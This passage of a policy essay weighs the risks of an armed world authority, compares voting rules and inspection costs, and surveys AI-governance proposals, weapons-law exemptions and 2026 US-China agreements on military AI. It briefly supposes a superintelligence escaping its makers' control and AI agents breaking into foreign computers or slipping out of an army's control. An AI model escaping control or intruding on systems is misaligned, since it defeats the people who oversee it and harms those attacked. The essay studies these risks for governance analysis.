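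Even a 25 per cent risk could be worth taking if the alternative were bad enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent a year. Over a thousand years, the chance of at least one such war would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed, but he thinks that people who demand drastic action have often exaggerated the danger. The comparison also depends on whether survivors could rebuild after a nuclear war, since the tyranny he imagines lasts at least a thousand years.

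*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, ranks the danger of permanent totalitarian rule somewhat below the most urgent problems because it would take several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then make its position permanent. An armed world authority would already have taken the first step, however good its founders' intentions.

### Would wars between states become civil wars?

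Another objection is that a world state would abolish war between states only in name. If Russia fought the authority's army, the conflict might legally be a civil war, but the missiles would do the same damage as in a war between Russia and NATO. The American Civil War killed more American soldiers than either world war, although the two sides had shared a government for over seventy years.

The seriousness of this objection depends on which weapons the states still have. A country with only lightly armed police could start a rebellion but not a nuclear war. Campbell Craig, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that a world government without a monopoly of war-making weapons would eventually come into conflict with a nuclear power, and might then collapse or have to fight. He gives the example of a Russian invasion of the Baltic states, which such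 a government would have to accept or resist by war.

The danger would shrink as states gave up their arsenals, but some would remain because the authority's own army could split, leaving both sides with heavy weapons.

### An authority that controls only weapons

One answer to Kant and Caplan is a federal system in which the authority deals only with weapons and states keep their own parliaments, taxes and schools. The authority would have no lawful power to censor newspapers or run an economy. People could also still compare one country with another, and Caplan thinks such comparisons undermined totalitarian rule.

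The law professor Ilya Somin (2017) argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". If the authority controlled only weapons, people could still move to a country with lower taxes or a freer press, but they could not escape the weapons rules or the officers who enforced them.

This limit is hard to maintain for dual-use technology. Caplan expects that a world environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental rules affect so much of the economy. An authority over nuclear warheads would have a narrow task, but one over pathogens, drones and software could demand a say in medicine, farming and telecommunications without exceeding its mandate. Altmann's case for a world authority rests mainly on dual-use technologies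 like these.

### How many votes should each country have?

Suppose the 193 members of the United Nations vote on whether to send the authority's troops into a country that refuses inspection. The table compares three voting rules, using United Nations population estimates for 2025, when the world had about 8.2 billion people.

| Rule | What the proposal needs | A possible winning side |
|---|---|---|
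| One state, one vote | 97 states | The 97 smallest states, with about 280 million people, or 3.4 per cent of the world |
| Votes by population | States with more than half the world's people | India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, with 4.2 billion people, or 51 per cent |
| Double majority | Both | The same seven states and any 90 others |

With one vote per state, Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would count as much as India, which has 1.46 billion. Governments representing a tiny minority of the world's people could send the army against a country even if the governments of most people had voted no. Weighting votes by population would prevent this, but seven governments could then outvote the other 186. Requiring a double majority, of both states and population, would prevent both problems but make action easier to block, since the 97 smallest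 states could stop a proposal supported by governments representing 96 per cent of humanity.

None of these rules would protect the countries that had to give up the most. The United States and Russia own most of the world's nuclear warheads but have only 6 per cent of its people, and they would have two of the 193 votes under the first rule. They would probably insist on a veto, which would leave the authority as powerless against them as the Security Council is today.

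Weighted votes also do nothing for people who cannot choose their government. If votes were weighted by population, China's rulers would cast 17 per cent of them, whatever the Chinese public thought. An elected world assembly would give citizens their own representatives. With one seat for every ten million people, it would have about 820 members, including 146 from India, 142 from China, 35 from the United States and 14 from Russia. The assembly could refuse to pay for an unlawful war or dismiss the official who ordered it.

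But states would run the elections, and a one-party state could fill its seats with loyal officials. Even where elections were free, a member with ten million constituents would be remote from them. Fang cites research that found political participation falls as communities grow, and Somin expects voters to know even less about a world government than about national ones.

Kant called a government despotic if the people who made the laws also carried them out, so even a democracy could be despotic. An assembly that wrote the rules on weapons and also commanded the army would meet that definition.

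### Judges, soldiers and warheads

Courts could keep these powers apart. If inspectors needed a judge's approval to enter a laboratory, they would find it harder to harass a government's critics or collect a company's secrets. A judge could also forbid an attack that exceeded the authority's mandate. But judges have no soldiers, so if a commander ignored a ruling, only his own subordinates could stop him.

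Delay is another difficulty, because a cheat can empty a small laboratory while a court decides whether to allow a search. The authority might be allowed to seal a building immediately but search it only after a judge agreed. That would protect the laboratory's secrets until the ruling, but it would also stop the laboratory's work.

Recruiting soldiers from many countries, as Clark and Sohn proposed for their world police, would prevent one government from turning the force into its own army, but it would not stop officers from seizing power. In one respect it might even help them, because soldiers may hesitate to fire on their neighbours, and most soldiers sent to any city would be strangers there.

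Limits on the authority's own arsenal would guard against the fastest kind of abuse, a nuclear attack. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) describes the scholar Elaine Scarry's argument that nuclear weapons let very few people kill very many. A nuclear attack happens too fast for Congress to authorise a war, and a world assembly would be no faster. If the authority could keep only disarmed warheads in storage, as Cheneval proposes, judges and assembly members would have time to object. Cheneval also argues that his authority would face stronger checks than today's nuclear powers do. The comparison is fair, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone.

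Dictators have mostly ruled with police and rifles, however, so an authority without nuclear weapons could still oppress people. Limits on its arsenal also conflict with its task, since it has to be able to overcome any weapons a state might have hidden. A constitution can delay or divide the use of force, but a tyrant could also use the force needed to defeat a rebel state.

### Deudney's order without a ruler

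Daniel Deudney, the political scientist whose ideas about weapons and the size of states influenced Wendt, wants to avoid this conflict by having no single ruler. Craig explains that Deudney would replace anarchy with "negarchy", an order in which states bind one another through shared laws, divided powers and strong arms control institutions. One of Deudney's models is the American tradition of dispersing power. He argues that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so it would not need the military apparatus that makes modern states dangerous to their own citizens.

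Deep arms control is a large part of this alternative. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, describes a continuum from modest limits to the near-complete removal of nuclear weapons. The goal at both ends is "lengthening the fuse", which gives leaders more time before a war starts. One such measure is a ban on ballistic missiles, which he thinks deserves more attention. A long-range missile covers 10,000 kilometres in about half an hour, while a bomber flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs about 11 hours.

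Deterrence could continue even after states had dismantled every warhead, because they would still know how to build new ones. A country that began to rearm would have to expect others to do the same. Deudney calls this "recessed" or "virtual" deterrence and traces the idea to the writer Jonathan Schell and to Oppenheimer. The system would not need a world army, so there would be none for anyone to seize.

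Craig does not think that Deudney's proposal solves the inspection problem. Nuclear weapons are easy to hide, so a regime that had to prevent secret rearmament would need substantial powers and would become the hierarchy that Deudney rejects. In 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff considered even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating inadequate. Craig also expects Russia and China to refuse to join, because they would see the regime as American rule under another name.

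His argument about hiding weapons is convincing for warheads and even more so for pathogens, but weaker for the missiles that carry warheads. Deudney points out that nuclear arms control has mainly limited delivery systems, and long-range missiles are large and need flight tests that other countries can detect. Recessed deterrence would also make a few hidden warheads less valuable, provided that other states could rebuild their own before the cheating state could dictate terms.

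But states that restrain one another without a common ruler may still have armies, which would have secrets to protect. Deudney's order could reduce the need for intrusive inspection of some weapons, but it would not make armed forces much more willing to open their laboratories. Craig insists on a world state with a monopoly of war-making weapons, but leaves others to work out how to keep it from becoming tyrannical.

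### What searches would cost laboratories and their staff

If inspectors could enter any small laboratory, many people with no connection to weapons would have to submit to inspection. Deudney calls the damage that counter-terrorism does to individual rights "liberty fallout". The writer Robert Wright considers such inspections a small sacrifice. In a passage that Caplan quotes, Wright asks whether people would rather lose "sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life", and assumes that inspectors would come only if evidence pointed to someone. Caplan calls this best-case thinking.

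Suppose that one of 50,000 small laboratories is making a weapon. A screening system flags 99 per cent of guilty laboratories and 1 per cent of innocent ones, and inspectors search every laboratory it flags. They would very probably find the culprit, but they would also search about 500 innocent laboratories. If each search stopped ten people's work for a week, scientists would lose about 100 working years. If inspectors instead searched 10,000 laboratories at random, scientists would lose about 2,000 working years and the inspectors would probably miss the culprit. These numbers are invented, but they show why Wright's condition matters so much. Even with an unusually accurate system, almost all the laboratories the inspectors searched would be innocent.

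Inspections could also do harm that is harder to measure. Scientists might avoid all research on dangerous pathogens, including research that could lead to vaccines. Inspectors would see unpublished results and perhaps patients' records, and a dictatorship's police might try to use the inspectors' files against dissidents. The authority could forbid inspectors to report anything except weapons violations, and courts could reject any other evidence from inspections, but neither rule would restrain secret police who punish people without trial.

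Authorities might be able to search fewer laboratories if they checked the supply of genetic material. A chapter on biotechnology in Bostrom and Ćirković's book suggests that falling prices could lead laboratories to order long pieces of DNA from a few central suppliers. An international clearing house could then use software to screen every order without disturbing honest researchers. But a supplier that refused to take part could sell to anybody the others turned away. The clearing house would also hold a record of much of the world's genetic research, which would be valuable to spies and to any government that gained control of it.

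### Who would inspect the authority?

The authority might have the world's most powerful weapons, and it would probably need biodefence laboratories to study what a violator could build. Those laboratories would raise the same suspicions as national ones do now. Cheneval's independent oversight body would help only if someone also checked that body.

Mutual inspection would avoid the need for an endless series of overseers. The authority would inspect national laboratories and police depots, while teams from its member states inspected its own bases and laboratories. Each side would have a reason to look carefully. This would apply Deudney's principle of mutual restraint to the kind of armed authority he wants to avoid. It would work only as long as the states could act on what they found, for example by withholding money or recalling their citizens from the force.

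The authority's generals could cite military necessity against these inspections, arguing that if a member might be hiding missiles, its inspectors must not learn where the authority keeps its own. This argument would be strong for mobile missiles, which depend on concealment. It would be weaker for disarmed warheads in storage, since the authority could publish their locations without revealing how to defeat its combat-ready forces. But a neighbouring government would then know which buildings to seize, so the authority would need guards strong enough to stop it.

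## Do proposals for governing advanced AI include such an authority, and how do they treat armed forces?

Several groups of researchers want to stop states and companies from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. None of their best-known plans would create a world army. The plans differ over who may build the most advanced systems and who may stop others from building them.

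The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, has drafted a treaty between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead the treaty. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving a single international body the exclusive right to build advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) describes rivals who restrain one another by threatening sabotage.

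| | Threatened sabotage | MIRI's treaty | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build the most advanced AI | Any state that its rivals do not stop | Nobody, possibly for decades | MAGIC alone |
| Who inspects | Each state's spies | A technical body, and the United States and China separately | Left open |
| Who enforces | Each rival | Member states | Member states, by rules left open |
| Military projects | Likely targets | The outline names no exception | Only narrow systems allowed |

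### MIRI's limits on chips and research

The MIRI draft would prohibit training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the limit. Member states would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 high-end chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025.

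If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third every year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in 67 days. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers, which may be impossible to monitor. AI would then present the problem Altmann describes, that inspectors need to be able to search anywhere.

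MIRI proposes banning research that makes AI training more efficient. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, so they would not have to inspect most home computers but would have to monitor a whole profession.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body would run the inspections, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher suggests staffing such a body with people from certain member countries, and notes that the choice of staff affects how risky inspection is for the host. The United States and China would also each check the other independently. That should reassure them about cheating, but they would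 lose the secrecy that a neutral inspectorate could offer. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

The limits depend on how much computing a project uses, regardless of who owns the chips. An exception for armed forces would defeat the purpose, since Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence would threaten everybody, whoever built it. They name secret state-backed projects within member countries as one of the two main threats to the agreement. Inspectors would therefore need at least enough access to military data centres to confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model there.

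An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from both the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which treat armed forces very differently. The nuclear treaty lets five countries keep their arsenals without compulsory inspection, while the chemical convention applies to every member's military sites. An AI treaty led by two great powers could easily become as unequal as the nuclear treaty, even if that was not the intention.

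Enforcement under MIRI's proposed treaty would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and states could then disrupt a forbidden project by other means. This might work against a small country. If China or the United States broke the rules, only the other would be strong enough to stop it. The treaty would give that country agreed grounds for a confrontation, but it would not provide a police force.

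### MAGIC as the only builder

Like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, MAGIC would make every national version of a dangerous activity illegal. *Taking control* (2023) describes closed facilities, an isolated computer network and security clearances for staff. MAGIC would study how to control very capable AI, share the benefits, and prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. Without rivals, its researchers would have no reason to hurry.

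How MAGIC would prevent illegal development is unclear. Member states would impose a moratorium on everyone else, but Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether this is politically feasible and what rules would enforce it. They would allow narrow AI models, so an army could presumably keep software that does one job, such as recognising tanks, but it could not build a general system of its own.

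MAGIC comes closest to a world authority, and it might acquire a monopoly of force without recruiting soldiers. Many people who want their own country to be the first to build superintelligence believe that it would overpower any army. If they are right, whoever controlled MAGIC's system could also overpower any army. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that the few people controlling an American superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup more likely to succeed. MAGIC's directors would have that advantage over every country. *Taking control* promises democratic oversight, but a parliament or the public would find it hard to oversee a laboratory that only people with clearances may enter.

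### Sabotage in place of inspection

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that seemed about to gain dominance through AI would face cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, physical attacks on its data centres. They think the great powers are already more or less in this position. To make it safer, they suggest that governments build data centres far from cities and agree on how such a conflict would escalate.

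This plan does not fully avoid the transparency-security trade-off. No government would have to sign a treaty or admit a foreign inspector, but the saboteur still has to know how far a rival's project has got. If its spies misjudge the progress, it may attack a harmless project or attack too late. A government that fears sabotage also has good reason to hide its data centres or put them underground. An attack can also end existing inspections, as it did in Iran.

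Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear power might risk a limited attack on American data centres, using conventional or cyber weapons, if it expected the war to stay limited. Such expectations can be wrong. Armed forces would both enforce this system and be its likely targets, and no court would decide whether an attack had been justified.

### Does the trade-off have to be solved?

The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational enough to know it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be a terrible idea. A nuclear rival about to lose its deterrent might attack first. A system that could defeat every army might also escape its makers' control. A hurried, secret project would leave the public with no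 say over who held the resulting power.

Both governments would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence. This makes their situation a Stag Hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did and contradict their text.) If *p* is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back is better when:

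10*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11 per cent. With such payoffs, inspectors could miss a lot and still give each government enough confidence.

But the result depends heavily on the value of 0 given to being the only one to hold back. A government that expects this would leave it at its rival's mercy might value it at −100 instead. It would then hold back only if it were about 93 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman can answer that losing a race is hardly worse than a race that ends in nuclear war or an uncontrollable machine. Whether a government accepts this depends on how likely it thinks those disasters are.

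In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it does not build one, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. If it cares only about survival, it will therefore build. Inspection would reverse this choice if it stopped more than half of China's attempts, because the risk from China would then fall below 10 per cent. If the United States thought its own risk of losing control was only 2 per cent, inspection would have to stop more than 90 per cent of attempts. So Katzke and Futerman are right that the trade-off need not be solved perfectly, but only for governments that already fear what they might build.

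Timing is a harder problem for Katzke and Futerman. They argue that superintelligence can give a decisive advantage only if it brings a very rapid leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A faster leap would leave other governments less time to respond after inspectors detect a violation. Katzke and Futerman expect satellites to reveal the huge data centres such a project needs during construction, but this would not expose a forbidden training run in an existing commercial data centre. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

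Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty. They acknowledge that a country that already has the chips could break out of the agreement quickly, while rebuilding the chip industry from nothing might take a decade or more. They would still let the chips exist so that people can keep using today's AI.

Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping large training clusters apart from computers that serve the armed forces, so that inspectors don't see military secrets. This precaution is sensible and would cost little. They doubt that arms control for AI in general can succeed, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. They would therefore leave armed drones, automated cyberattacks and AI that designs biological weapons to separate agreements, so even a successful treaty on superintelligence could leave most military AI unregulated.

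### Defence exemptions in AI law

Existing AI laws already leave out military AI. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. For example, the Act does not apply to a company's software for identifying people in drone footage if only an army uses it, but it does apply if the company also sells the software to the police for ordinary criminal investigations.

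The Act's preamble gives two main reasons: national security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, and public international law is a more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason would be more persuasive if international law had specific rules on such systems and a body to check compliance.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the convention. A state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The defence exemption reflects the limits of the organisation rather than a judgement about AI, since its founding statute of 1949 already excluded national defence from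 its work.

An army does not have to prove to a court in either case that secrecy about a particular system is necessary, because the military necessity argument has already been accepted for a whole category of use. Euratom's exemption for defence was a similar bargain.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The most direct attempt to limit military AI concerns weapons that select and attack targets by themselves after a person activates them. The operator may not know exactly what, when or where such a weapon will strike (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

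Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on possible elements of an instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings.

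After negotiating all night, the conference reached a compromise on 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

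The opponents had given their reasons in earlier rounds. In a 2018 paper for the talks, the United States argued that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and so reduce civilian casualties. It has long held that the existing law of war is adequate, a view Russia and Israel have shared. Russia also objected in 2017 that civilian and military autonomous systems use the same technology, so restrictions could deprive people of its benefits.

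Russia's point about dual use is correct, and it is one reason inspectors would struggle to verify a ban. It is a weaker argument against a rule on conduct, such as requiring a person to approve each attack, because that rule would not restrict civilian robots. The American claim about accuracy could be true of some weapons, but the best evidence would come from tests and combat records that armed forces keep secret, so outsiders have to take much of the claim on trust. Existing law does apply to these weapons, but it mostly lets others judge an attack after it has happened.

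Ukraine was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. At the time, it was fighting for survival in a war in which both sides use drones heavily. Military need alone therefore does not explain why a state opposes a treaty, though Ukraine may have expected Russia to block one.

The Greek news site InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers want states to prepare for talks outside the 1980 convention, where no single country could block them. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, but the United States and Russia never joined, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too. Inspection would be a problem wherever the talks take place, because autonomy is hard to inspect, and the 1980 convention has no inspectorate.

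### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China agreed at a summit in May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post (2026)). In September they announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI". The dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

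Before the next summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The exchange could be useful, but each government would still do its own testing and decide what to tell the other.

An incident channel also depends on what governments choose to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to be reported. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.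 An army might be less willing to report losing control of an offensive cyber agent than a company would be to report losing control of an agent during a test, because the army would have to reveal that it had such an agent, and perhaps which weaknesses the agent was exploiting.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is less specific, reporting only that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden,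 then US president, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent's version covers more than nuclear weapons, but the word "major" can be read loosely. A general who orders an offensive and lets software choose every target has still put a human in charge of the major operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with China, without giving details. Three days before the summit, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

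President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reached the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The accord, which the Associated Press describes as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor might find that a company had neglected its own safety rules, but an accord with companies gives no foreign government a way to check what the American armed forces do with AI.

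None of the terms these governments have published gives an inspector access to a military AI system. Their position on international courts is also moving away from the kind of authority Altmann proposed, which would apply international criminal law inside states. At their joint meeting in Shenzhen, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A world authority would have to remove that immunity before it could prosecute a defence minister for running a forbidden AI project.
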